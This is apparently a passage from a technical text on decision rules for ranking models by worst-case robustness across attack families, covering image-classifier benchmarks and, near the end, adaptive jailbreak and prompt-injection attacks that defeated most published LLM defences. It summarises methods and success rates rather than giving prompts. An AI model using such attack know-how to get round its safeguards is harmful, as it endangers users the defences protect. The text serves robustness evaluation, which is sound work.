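Evidence about how common each attack has been is of little help against someone who looks for the attack that works best on a particular model. A buyer who expects such an attacker could instead use the maximin rule, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. If s(m, f) is the score of model m under family f, then

- maximin choice = the model m with the largest value of (minimum over families f of s(m, f))

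In the running example this is B, with a worst-family score of 45.

Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, observes that nearly everyone agrees one should not choose a dominated option, but that no rule is clearly best for choosing among the rest. None of the three models dominates another, so a buyer needs a further reason to use maximin. The reason could be that an opponent will bring about the worst outcome, or that the buyer doesn't know how likely each outcome is.

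### An opponent who picks the worst family

The mathematician John von Neumann studied two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the attacker sees which model the buyer has picked before choosing a family. The attacker will use F2 against A, F3 against B, and F1 or F2 against C. The worst-family score is then a forecast, and a buyer who calculates expected values will also choose B, because the worst family has a probability of 1.

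This argument needs three premises:

- The attacker wants the defender to lose as much as possible.
- The attacker knows which family works best against the chosen model.
- The attacker can use that family at no extra cost.

Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, applied theorems about zero-sum games to statistics. The statistician's "opponent" is the unknown state of the world, which isn't chosen to increase the statistician's losses. Wald defended the rule, in a passage Manski quotes, by saying that it seems reasonable when the probabilities do not exist or the experimenter doesn't know them.

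The statistician James Berger thought this too generous. Senn (1994), in *Fisher's Game with the Devil*, quotes him as saying that guarding against the worst case is clearly appropriate only when an intelligent opponent is trying to maximise your loss. The title refers to Ronald Fisher, who asked experimenters to imagine the Devil choosing the crop yields in a field trial. Critics replied that the yields come from nature, which is not malevolent and has no knowledge of the experimenter. Attackers are often malevolent and can learn about the model, so Berger's condition fits attacks much better than it fits field trials.

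### Choosing without probabilities

Now suppose the buyer has no idea which families attackers will use. Several rules compete in this situation, and they disagree about the running example:

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score with equal weights | 60 | 55 | 51.7 | A |
| Maximin (lowest score) | 20 | 45 | 40 | B |
| Minimax regret (greatest regret, lower is better) | 35 | 30 | 50 | B |
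| Hurwicz's rule, half the weight on the best score | 55 | 55 | 57.5 | C |
| Maxmin expected utility, each family at least 20% of attacks | 44 | 51 | 47 | B |

A model's regret under a family is the gap between its score and the best score in the table for that family. A's greatest regret is 35, under F2, where the best score is B's 55. B's is 30, under F3, where the best score is C's 75, and C's is 50, under F1, where the best score is A's 90. Minimax regret means choosing the model whose greatest regret is smallest.

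The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 and called maximin "ultrapessimistic". He pointed out that maximin can lead people to act as if they knew nothing, however much evidence they collect. Manski confirmed that maximin completely ignores the trial data when it is used to choose between treatments after a clinical trial. With attack families, maximin gives the same choice however common each family is in the logs, unless the logs rule a family out.

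Regret is misleading when attackers respond to the defender's choice. B's regret of 30 assumes that a buyer who had chosen C would still have faced F3. But the attacker would have switched to F1 or F2, leaving C with 40, so the buyer of B lost nothing by not choosing C.

The regret ranking can also change when someone adds a model. Suppose model H scores 30, 30 and 85. The best score on F3 rises to 85, so B's greatest regret rises from 30 to 40, while A's stays at 35. Minimax regret now selects A, although H has the greatest regret of all. The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this kind of reversal a serious defect. Manski replies that the reversal never leads to a dominated choice when the rule selects a single option, and that the effect on welfare is what matters. That reply is reasonable for a single purchase, but on a public leaderboard a developer could enter a weak model to change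 the winner.

### Between the extremes

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed his rule in 1951 for cases where evidence is too sparse to assign probabilities. It gives a weight α to the best outcome and the rest to the worst:

- Hurwicz score = α × highest score + (1 − α) × lowest score

With α = 0 this rule is maximin. In the running example, B wins if α is below 1/3, C wins between 1/3 and 4/7, and A wins above 4/7. C can win even though it has the lowest average, because the rule ignores each model's middle score. The best score matters only if the attacker chooses the least effective family, so a buyer who faces deliberate attackers has little reason to give it weight.

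*Maxmin expected utility* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) offers a more useful compromise between the average and the worst case. The buyer lists every set of weights that seems plausible, calculates each model's lowest expected score over that list, and chooses the model whose lowest score is highest. If the list contains only equal weights, the rule gives the plain average. If it contains every possible set of weights, the rule gives maximin, because the list then includes sets that put all the weight on each model's worst family.

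Suppose the buyer knows only that each family makes up at least a share m of attacks. In the least favourable case, all the remaining attacks come from the model's worst family. The lowest expected scores are then

- A: 20 + 120m
- B: 45 + 30m
- C: 40 + 35m

With m = 0.2 these are 44, 51 and 47. A overtakes B only if m exceeds about 0.28, close to the equal shares of 0.33. A buyer using this rule therefore needs fairly precise knowledge of the attacks to choose A.

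Sometimes the buyer doesn't need to look at the lowest expected score, because the same model is better under every plausible set of weights. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* reserves the term "objectively rational" for such choices. If the buyer is sure that F2's share of attacks is between 10% and 40%, which is below the break-even point of about 42%, A is better than B throughout that range. If F2's share could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, A is better under some weights and B under others. The lowest expected scores are then 40 for A and 48 for B, so the buyer would choose B under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

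### Milnor's axioms

One can also choose between rules by deciding which general conditions a rule should meet. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, did this for equal weights, maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret. Suppes (1955), in *Review of Decision Processes*, reports that none of the four rules meets every condition on Milnor's list, but that each is the only rule that meets a certain subset of them.

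Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, list the seven conditions that single out maximin. Three are familiar: the rule must rank all options without cycles, prefer an option that is better in every case, and not jump when scores change slightly. For attack families, the other four are:

- **Symmetry:** the names of the models and families don't matter.
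- **Row adjunction:** adding a model doesn't change the order of the others.
- **Column duplication:** adding an exact copy of a family changes nothing.
- **Convexity:** if two models tie, tossing a coin to choose between them is at least as good as either.

A small example shows how these lead to maximin. Suppose one model scores 20 and 90 on two families of attacks, and another scores 90 and 20. The two models tie by symmetry. If we add a copy of the second family, the scores become 20, 90, 90 and 90, 20, 20, and the models still tie by column duplication. So when a model's highest score is 90 and its lowest is 20, its middle score makes no difference.

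Two models that score 90, 20, 20 and 20, 90, 20 tie by symmetry, and a coin toss between them has expected scores of 55, 55, 20. By convexity the coin toss is at least as good as either model, although the highest score has fallen from 90 to 55 and the lowest is unchanged. Repeating this step brings the highest score as close to 20 as one likes, so the highest score can't matter either, which leaves only the lowest.

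The argument requires a buyer to treat a model that scores 90 on two of three families as no better than one that scores 20 on two of three. That might be acceptable to someone who doesn't even know how many families there are, but an evaluator usually knows more.

The four rules break different conditions:

| Condition | Equal weights | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a family changes nothing | Fails | Meets | Meets | Meets |
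| Adding the same bonus to all models on one family changes nothing | Meets | Fails | Fails | Meets |
| Adding a model doesn't change the order of the others | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Randomising between tied models is no worse | Meets | Meets | Fails, unless α = 0 | Meets |

In the earlier examples, equal weights failed the first condition and maximin failed the second. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, justifies the bonus condition by arguing that people should make the best choice they can, and that what nature gives or takes away regardless of their choice shouldn't affect it. An attacker differs from nature because raising all the F2 scores would give attackers a reason to switch to another family.

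Puppe and Schlag found a further gap in the ignorance argument. Milnor assumed in his proof that the same outcomes are possible in every state of the world. If every outcome in some bad state is worse than every outcome in the others, his conditions also allow a rule that ignores the bad state and applies maximin to the rest. Suppose no model could score above 5 on one strong family of attacks, while scores on the other families are always above 20. Maximin would rank the models by the strong family alone, but Milnor's conditions would no longer require this.

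Ignorance is therefore a weak reason to choose maximin over its rivals. The opponent argument depends only on the three premises about the attacker, not on Milnor's axioms.

### Randomising between models

So far the buyer has had to choose one model, and the attacker has known which. If the attacker had to commit to a family first, the best choice would be F2, and the buyer would respond with B and keep 55 rather than 45.

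If neither side moves first, no pair of choices is stable. Against B the attacker prefers F3, against F3 the buyer prefers C, against C the attacker can use F2, and against F2 the buyer prefers B again. Von Neumann showed that randomising resolves this. Karlin and Peres (2015) explain in *Game Theory, Alive* that one player can guarantee an expected gain of at least a certain amount, and the other can guarantee an expected loss of at most the same amount, even if each knows the other's strategy. They call this amount the value of the game.

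Suppose the defender uses B with probability q and C otherwise. The expected score is 40 + 15q under F2 and 75 − 30q under F3. These are equal when q = 7/9:

| Family | B | C | B with probability 7/9, C with 2/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 65 | 40 | 59.4 |
| F2 | 55 | 40 | 51.7 |
| F3 | 45 | 75 | 51.7 |

An attacker who knows the probabilities but not which model will answer can do no better than leave 51.7 inputs unbroken, compared with 45 for B alone. The defender can't improve on this either. An attacker who uses F2 two thirds of the time and F3 one third holds B and C to 51.7 and A to 36.7. (C's average score is also 51.7, but that is a coincidence.)

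Researchers have also studied randomised defences for image classifiers. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives a simple case in which an attacker can always fool either of two classifiers on a certain input. If the defender picks one of them at random, any attack on that input fails half the time. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that for any single classifier, some random mixture has a better worst-case guarantee, provided that the attacker faces at least a small penalty for attacking. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, their mixture had 55% accuracy under a strong attack adapted to the defence, compared with 42% for standard adversarial training. The experiment is weaker evidence than the proof, because many defences that did well in early tests later failed against better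 attacks.

The gain depends on the attacker having one try with one family. Suppose instead that the defender draws a model for each input and sticks with it, while the attacker can try every family. B then keeps 15 inputs and C keeps 40, so the mixture keeps about 20.6 on average (7/9 × 15 + 2/9 × 40). Using C every time would keep 40, and no mixture does better.

Drawing a new model for every query is even worse, because an input then survives a persistent attacker only if both B and C resist every family on it, which is true of at most 15 inputs. Repeated attacks from just one family can succeed on many of the other inputs. If B resists F3 on an input and C doesn't, the input survives one F3 attack with probability 7/9, but ten with probability (7/9)¹⁰, or about 8%.

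In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call an attacker's gain from repeated attempts the nag factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. They tested it on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote on the label. They compared the ordinary version, which draws new noise for every query, with one that always reuses the same noise. The ordinary version was less robust when the attacker could resubmit a picture many times, even with 100 copies per vote.

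Randomness still helped one of the tested defences, DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating model. Under a standard attack, the original version had 88% robust accuracy and a version with fixed noise had 67%. Alternating between only three fixed noise patterns restored the full 88%. The nag factor also rests on the assumption that attackers can make repeated queries easily and with little risk. A defender who can block an attacker after one failed attempt may keep some of the gain from randomising.

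### Harsanyi's objection

In the 1970s the philosopher John Rawls used maximin in a theory of justice. He imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it, and argued that they would judge each society by its worst-off member. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected that maximin lets an unlikely disaster decide everything, so someone who followed it consistently could never cross a street. In his example, a person must choose between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, so maximin chooses New York, however small the chance of a crash and however much better the Chicago job is.

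Harsanyi discusses Rawls's replies to objections like this. One reply is that maximin gives reasonable results in some situations. Harsanyi agrees, but says these are the situations in which it gives about the same results as maximising expected value.

Rawls also rejected using probabilities that have no empirical basis. Harsanyi answers that nobody can avoid them. Suppose someone offers you a choice between $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. Whichever you choose, you act as if that result had a probability of at least one half. Someone who follows maximin likewise acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain.

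A different reply applies in security. Choosing model A makes an attack with F2 more likely if attackers know A's weakness, whereas taking the Chicago job doesn't make the plane more likely to crash. When attackers know the weakness, it is correct to treat the worst family as almost certain. This reply depends on the premises of the opponent argument.

### When the premises fail

**Unequal harm.** Suppose each failure under F1 or F3 costs the defender $10, and each failure under F2 costs $1. A's greatest possible loss is $300, under F3, compared with $550 for B and $600 for C, so maximin applied to money chooses A instead of B. Even this rule may be too pessimistic. An attacker who earns the same from every success would use F2 against A, because it succeeds on 80 inputs, and the defender would lose only $80. The two sides' interests are not directly opposed, so the defender has to predict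 what the attacker wants.

**Unequal effort for the attacker.** Pinot and colleagues account for the attacker's effort by subtracting a penalty from the attacker's success, based on how many inputs the attacker alters or how large the changes are. A penalty can also apply to a whole family. Suppose F2 carries a penalty of 60 successes and the other families carry none. Against A, the attacker then scores 80 − 60 = 20 with F2 and 30 with F3, so the attacker uses F3 and A keeps 70 inputs. B still keeps 45 and C still keeps 40, so A goes from the worst choice to the best.

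**Attackers who do not optimise.** Suppose a share t of attackers know the model's weak family and use it, and the rest choose a family at random. Then

- expected score = (1 − t) × average score + t × worst-family score

This gives 60 − 40t for A and 55 − 10t for B, so B is better once t exceeds 1/6. C is never best. In this example, choosing by maximin is right even if most attackers do not optimise.

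Maximin can also make the wrong choice when most attackers optimise. Suppose model J scores 95, 95 and 44 against F1, F2 and F3. Maximin selects B, whose worst score is 45. If the attackers who do not optimise use F3 only 1% of the time and split the rest equally between F1 and F2, J survives about 94% of their attacks and B about 60%. B is then the better choice only if more than about 97% of attackers know the weak family. Harsanyi's objection applies here even though the attackers are intelligent, because maximin gives up about 35 points against attackers who do not optimise to gain one point against those who do.

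## Worst family and worst attack on each input

Model B has the best worst-family score, so it is the maximin choice, but model C has the best per-input worst case. To choose between them, a buyer has to judge what the attacker can do after a failed attempt.

### Why the per-input figure is never higher

Write s(x, f) for the result on input x under family f, again 1 for correct behaviour and 0 for failure. A minimum can't exceed any of the values it covers, so for every input x and every family f,

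- minimum over all families g of s(x, g) ≤ s(x, f)

Averaging both sides over the inputs gives

- per-input worst case ≤ score on family f

The per-input worst case can't exceed the score on any family, including the lowest-scoring one. It equals the worst-family score only when the worst family breaks every input that any other family breaks.

The per-input worst case also has a lower limit, because the families together can't break more inputs than the sum of what each breaks alone. If three families each break 5 inputs out of 100, the per-input worst case is between 85 and 95. If ten families each break 5, it is between 50 and 95. With many families, the family scores alone give little information about the per-input figure.

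### One family or several

The worst-family score describes an attacker who uses one family of attacks on every input, for example by running a single script. The per-input worst case describes an attacker who notices a failure and tries another family on the same input. If this attacker has a copy of the model, they can make all the failed attempts in private, and the defender sees only the attack that works.

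Against B, an attacker who starts with F3 leaves 45 inputs unbroken. Using F2 on those leaves 25, and using F1 on the rest leaves 15. If the defender blocks people after two failed attempts, the relevant figure is 25, which is neither of the two worst cases.

Attackers can also mix two families on one input. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who splits a fixed budget, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted pixel change. On CIFAR-10 photographs, this lowered one model's accuracy from a per-input worst case of 65.7% to 56.0%. On handwritten digits, the drop was from 83.8% to 62.6%. The per-input worst case covers only the attacks on the evaluator's list, so other attacks can lower accuracy further.

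### AutoAttack

Within a single threat model, one reason to take a minimum holds however attackers behave. Robust accuracy counts a picture as broken if any permitted change defeats the model. Nobody can check every change, so evaluators run attacks that search for a damaging one. An attack may miss a damaging change, but any it finds is real, so the accuracy measured with it on the tested pictures is either right or too high. Counting a picture as broken when any attack succeeds therefore brings the estimate closer to the truth.

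Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, used this principle to build AutoAttack, which combines four attacks:

- two versions of Auto-PGD, which follows the model's gradient and takes smaller steps when progress stalls; the versions use different measures of the model's error
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label
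- Square Attack, which tries random changes and doesn't use the gradient

*ROBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) explains that the public leaderboard RobustBench saves time by running each of its four attacks only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. The result is the same as running all four on every picture.

Croce and Hein tested 49 non-randomised models from published papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. These are four of the CIFAR-10 models, with the average of the four attacks added:

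| Defence by | Auto-PGD, version 1 | Auto-PGD, version 2 | FAB | Square | Average | AutoAttack | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 46.7 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Kim and Wang | 56.64 | 35.93 | 35.41 | 61.30 | 47.3 | 34.22 | 57.23 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 43.0 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 31.3 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

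Kim and Wang's model has a slightly higher average across the attacks than Madry's, but scores almost 10 points lower under AutoAttack. The model by Pang and colleagues averages 31.3%, although two of the attacks succeed on every picture. The average is misleading here because a weak search's failure to find a successful attack is little evidence that the model is robust.

In Croce and Hein's main results, the robust accuracy under AutoAttack is at most about 2.2 percentage points below the robust accuracy under the strongest single attack. Most of the benefit of combining attacks comes from including at least one that works, and which one works varies between models. For example, FAB did not lower the accuracy of the model by Xiao and colleagues, but Square Attack made it misclassify most images.

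It is less clear that evaluators should combine attackers with different levels of access. Maho and colleagues measured how large a change was needed to halve the accuracy of each of 16 classifiers. On average, attackers with full access to the model needed a change about one twentieth as large as the change needed by attackers who saw only its labels. The minimum across both groups would always come from the attackers with full access, and would hide that models which did better against one group tended to do worse against the other. This matters to a company that keeps its model private.

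### Training for the average or the maximum

Developers can also use these summaries as training goals. Tramèr and Boneh trained classifiers on altered pictures in two ways. Their "avg" method trains on one altered version of each picture from every family. Their "max" method trains only on the most damaging version of each picture. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Pictures and families | "Avg" training: average | "Avg" training: per-input | "Max" training: average | "Max" training: per-input |
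|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, two kinds of pixel change | 62.5 | 59.4 | 64.1 | 61.1 |
| Photographs, pixel changes and rotations with shifts | 73.0 | 65.2 | 72.4 | 65.7 |
| Digits, three kinds of pixel change | 63.0 | 49.9 | 63.4 | 52.4 |
| Digits, pixel changes and rotations with shifts | 87.3 | 82.9 | 87.6 | 83.8 |

The "max" method gave the better per-input worst case every time, but by at most 2.5 points, and usually the better average too. Training on several families mattered much more than the choice between the two methods. A photograph classifier trained only against attacks that limit the largest pixel change was 71.0% accurate against those attacks and 16.4% accurate against attacks that limit the sum of the changes.

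Some trade-off between families may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh constructed a simple two-label task in which each input has one strong clue and many weak ones. A concentrated change can reverse the strong clue, and a small change to every feature can reverse the weak ones. They proved that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across the two kinds of change, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Real images are more complicated, so the proof doesn't show how large the trade-off is for them.

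Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, compared the two methods with their own, multi steepest descent (MSD). MSD builds one altered picture in small steps, trying a change of each kind at every step and keeping the most damaging. The averages below are calculated from their scores for each family.

| Pictures | Training | Average | Worst family | Per-input worst case |
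|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | "Avg" | 53.8 | 42.5 | 40.6 |
| Photographs | "Max" | 48.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Photographs | MSD | 55.1 | 48.0 | 47.0 |
| Digits | "Avg" | 54.8 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| Digits | "Max" | 55.2 | 51.0 | 42.1 |
| Digits | MSD | 65.2 | 62.7 | 58.4 |

On photographs, training for the maximum gave a lower per-input worst-case score than training for the average. Choosing a worst-case goal therefore doesn't guarantee the best worst-case result, because training may reach a poor solution. MSD had the best score on all three summaries for both kinds of picture, so a better method can sometimes remove the need to choose between average and worst case.

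The "max" method was also hard to tune. On digits, it exceeded 40% per-input accuracy with only about a tenth of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, while MSD exceeded 50% with about 40% of them. The gaps between worst-family and per-input scores in the table range from 1.0 to 8.9 points, well short of model B's 30 points but large enough to change a close ranking.

### MultiRobustBench

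The families in these experiments were few and mostly similar. For MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks. Three types limited pixel changes in different ways, one shifted colours, two distorted the picture spatially, two altered its compressed JPEG form, and one was limited by a learned measure of visual similarity.

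Some of these attacks are much harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues divide each accuracy by that of a reference model:

- competitiveness ratio = 100 × (model's robust accuracy) / (reference model's robust accuracy)

The reference is ResNet-18, a fairly small network, trained against the attack being tested. One leaderboard ranks models by their mean ratio and the other by their lowest ratio. The second ranking uses a worst-family score, not a per-input worst case, and treats each combination of attack type and strength as a separate family.

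The highest average score was 67.76, and the highest worst-case score was 3.30. The three models with the highest worst-case scores (3.30, 3.04 and 2.47) ranked fourth to sixth by average. They had the lowest accuracy on unaltered pictures, about 72%, compared with 88.87% for the model with the highest average.

A reference model's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 3.30 means some attack cut the leading model's accuracy to 3.3% or less. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common labels, so a program that labelled every picture "cat" would get 10% right under every attack. Its worst-case score would be at least 10, which would put it first on that leaderboard. The worst-case scores show that all 16 defences have a serious weakness, but they are a poor guide to which one to use.

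Dai and colleagues also trained classifiers for up to 200 passes over the data, using attacks based on visual similarity. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. They traced the fall to elastic distortions, which stretch the picture smoothly. Scores on the other types of attack generally rose. Adding elastic distortions to the training made little difference. Someone who looked only at the worst-case score would have concluded that longer training was harmful, although it helped against most of the attacks.

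In similar runs with pixel-change attacks, most of the fall came in the first 50 passes. An untrained network guesses at random, so it keeps about 10% accuracy even under the worst attack. Part of the fall therefore came from the network learning to recognise pictures, which gave the attacker something to exploit.

The rankings depend on the reference models as well. When Dai and colleagues divided a model's lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy, instead of taking the lowest ratio, the same three models came top but in reverse order. In the running example, changing the reference model changed which model had the best average, and it can also reorder the lowest ratios. If reference models score 90 on F1 and 60 on both F2 and F3, the lowest ratios are 72 for B and 44 for C. If they score 70 on F1, 60 on F2 and 90 on F3, the lowest ratios are 50 for B and 57 for C, so C moves ahead.

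The range of attack strengths also matters. MultiRobustBench includes changes of up to about 0.1 of each pixel's range, three times the usual 8/255. A model's accuracy can only fall as the limit on an attack rises, so its lowest accuracy for each type is at the strongest setting. Dividing by a reference only partly corrects for this.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often call the per-input worst case "union accuracy". *S2O* (2026) uses it to compare training methods against three kinds of pixel change. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) presents a classifier that sends each picture to specialised sub-networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with 100 labels, the classifier's union accuracy was 18.23%, compared with 15.21% for MSD. Its accuracy on one of the three families was 28.40%, so its worst-family accuracy is no higher than that and exceeds its union accuracy by at most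 about 10 points.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) trained classifiers against pixel changes and 18 semantic attacks, which transform the picture in other ways. Giving pixel changes more weight in training made the classifiers more robust to them and less robust to the semantic attacks, but overall robust accuracy stayed about the same, so that figure alone would not have shown the shift.

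The 11.2-point gap between average and worst case in *Auto-ART* is weaker evidence than it appears. It comes from ten CIFAR-10 classifiers built to resist attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. Their average score over several kinds of change was 12.3 points lower than their score under that limit, and their worst score was 23.5 points lower. The difference between these two drops is 11.2 points, but the abstract wrongly gives the gap between average and worst as 23.5.

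*Auto-ART*'s worst score is the lowest for any one kind of change, so the per-input figure could be lower still. It used only one attack for limits on the sum of the changes, where the models did worst. Its framework includes spatial and semantic changes, but it names no attacks for them in the experiment, and it gives no full table of scores by model. The results support the claim that classifiers trained against one kind of change can be much weaker against another, as Tramèr and Boneh had already found, but they don't reliably show how large the gap usually is.

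### Sampling error in a minimum

In an earlier example, a model with a true score of 50 on each of three families had an expected lowest score of about 46. With ten such families, again tested on separate samples of 100 inputs, the lowest score is on average about 1.54 standard errors below the true score. One standard error is 5 points, so the expected lowest score is about 42.

A second model that truly scores 42 on one family and 90 on the other nine also has an expected worst-family score of about 42, because the weak family will almost always come last. The minimum therefore makes the two models look equally weak, although the first model's true worst score is 8 points higher.

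The error grows with more families and shrinks with more inputs. The first model's expected minimum is about 40 with 30 families, and about 47.6 with ten families and 1,000 inputs for each. The error is also smaller if the evaluator tests every family on the same inputs and the families tend to break the same ones, because the families' scores then rise and fall together.

One remedy is to find the family with the lowest score on half of the inputs, then measure that family again on the other half. In the example, the second measurement averages 50, as it should. When the families differ, this method can slightly overestimate the lowest score, because the evaluator may pick the wrong family from the first half.

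If a regulator only wants to know whether every family's true score is above 40, the evaluator can test each family separately and pass the model only if every test succeeds. With 100 inputs and a 5% risk of error, each measured score must be at least 49. The evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of families, because a model with a true score of 40 or below on any family would have to be lucky on that family to pass.

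Failing a model because one family scored badly requires a correction for multiple testing. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Lowering the chance for each test to 0.5% reduces the overall chance to about 5%.

The per-input worst case doesn't have this sampling bias. It is an ordinary proportion, the share of inputs that survive every attack, so B's 15 has a standard error of about 3.6 points. But a judge's false positives accumulate over families as they do over repeated tries. If the false positive rate were 2% per family, independently, ten families would make about 18% of the truly unbroken inputs look broken. The evaluator should recheck each apparently successful attack, preferably with a different judge.

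Randomised models create a similar problem because they sometimes fail by chance. For these models, Croce and Hein ran their attacks five times and, for each picture, used the attack that did better on average. This is safer than counting a picture as broken after one lucky result.

### Scores that crowd at zero

As attacks get stronger, worst-case scores tend towards zero and stop separating models. Tramèr and Boneh's results on handwritten digits include an undefended classifier and one trained against a limit on the sum of the pixel changes:

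| Classifier | Limit on largest change | Limit on sum of changes | Limit on overall length | Worst family | Per-input worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on sum of changes | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The classifiers tie on both worst-case figures, although the second is far better on two of the three families. Leximin would compare their second-worst scores, 8.5 and 50.6, and rank the trained classifier higher. If there are many families, the evaluator could also average the lowest tenth of the scores, so that a single family doesn't determine the result.

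These remedies don't help with the per-input figure. For that, the evaluator could repeat the tests with tighter limits on the attacks until some inputs survive every attack and the models' scores differ. A report should state that the resulting ranking applies to weaker attackers.

### Comparing scores from different years

Adding an attack to the list can lower either worst-case figure or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. A model tested against 20 attacks in 2026 may therefore score lower than an equally robust model tested against five in 2020. An average can rise or fall when an attack is added.

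According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench deals with this by publishing two figures for each model, its accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, which takes account of other attacks. The AutoAttack figure allows comparison over time because the four attacks stay the same. A model by Wong and colleagues scored 43.21% in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests and has the same score in the March 2026 leaderboard data that *Auto-ART* reproduces. A 2023 model in the same data scores 70.69%, so there has been progress against these four attacks, though either model might be less accurate under newer ones.

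An evaluator who stores the outcome for each input can add attacks later and keep the old results comparable. To update a model's per-input worst case, the evaluator needs to run the new attack only on the inputs where every old attack failed. Updating the worst-family score requires running the new attack on all the inputs. In both cases the evaluator has to keep the older models available, or publish the old and new figures as separate series.

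## What an adaptive attacker does to each summary

No evaluator can test every possible attack, and an adaptive attacker may use one that the evaluator never tried. Any summary of scores on the tested attacks can therefore overstate how well the model resists such an attacker.

### Why a tested score is an upper bound

Let T be the set of attacks that the evaluator tested and P the set of all attacks that the threat model permits. T is a subset of P, so an input that survives everything in P also survives everything in T. The share of inputs that survive everything in P is the true worst case. Adding the inequalities for the other summaries gives

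- true worst case ≤ per-input worst case ≤ worst-family score ≤ average score

For model B the last three are 15, 45 and 55. The true worst case could be from 0 to 15, because an untested family F4 might break some or all of the remaining 15 inputs. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the model or the untested attacks.

A low score therefore proves a weakness, provided the recorded successes are real and not a judge's false positives. Model A's 20 under F2 shows that an attacker with F2 can break 80 of the 100 inputs, and no later test can reverse that. A high score shows only that the model resisted the attacks on the list.

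A model's measured accuracy can fall sharply under a stronger attack. In Croce and Hein's tests, 8 of the 49 models scored more than 30 points below the accuracy reported in their original papers. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a classifier that picks one of three networks at random for each query. On CIFAR-10 photographs it had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an attack designed for it. AutoAttack's score is a per-input worst case, so even the strictest of the three summaries was more than 70 points too high. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, but the same problem can arise in ordinary research. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examines a published defence that had also done well under AutoAttack. A stronger adaptive attack reduced its accuracy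 on CIFAR-10 to 11%.

### Adaptive tests of published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it and gave it a large computing budget. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 human attackers. On a subset of the scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans collectively succeeded every time.

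Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure, so the benchmarks differ, and they warn that these figures are "not necessarily comparable across defenses". PIGuard may therefore not be the best of the twelve defences, even though it held attackers to a 71% success rate.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* also tests PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. Its adaptive attacks succeeded against them at most 50% of the time, compared with 71%, 95% and 96% in Nasr and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different models and attacks, so the difference could have several causes. Still, a defence's score under one adaptive attack is also only an upper bound on its robustness.

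Research on image classifiers had already shown this. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied 13 defences from leading conferences. The developers of almost all of them had run adaptive tests, which was rare in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, so they concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the 13 are not a random sample of the field.

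The result of an adaptive test also depends on the attack designer's skill. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked a defended language model with 50 harmful requests and succeeded 88.0% of the time. Changing any one of four design choices in the attack cut this to between 8.0% and 42.7%. An evaluator who got one of those choices wrong could have reported that the defence stopped 92% of attacks.

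### When developers know the list

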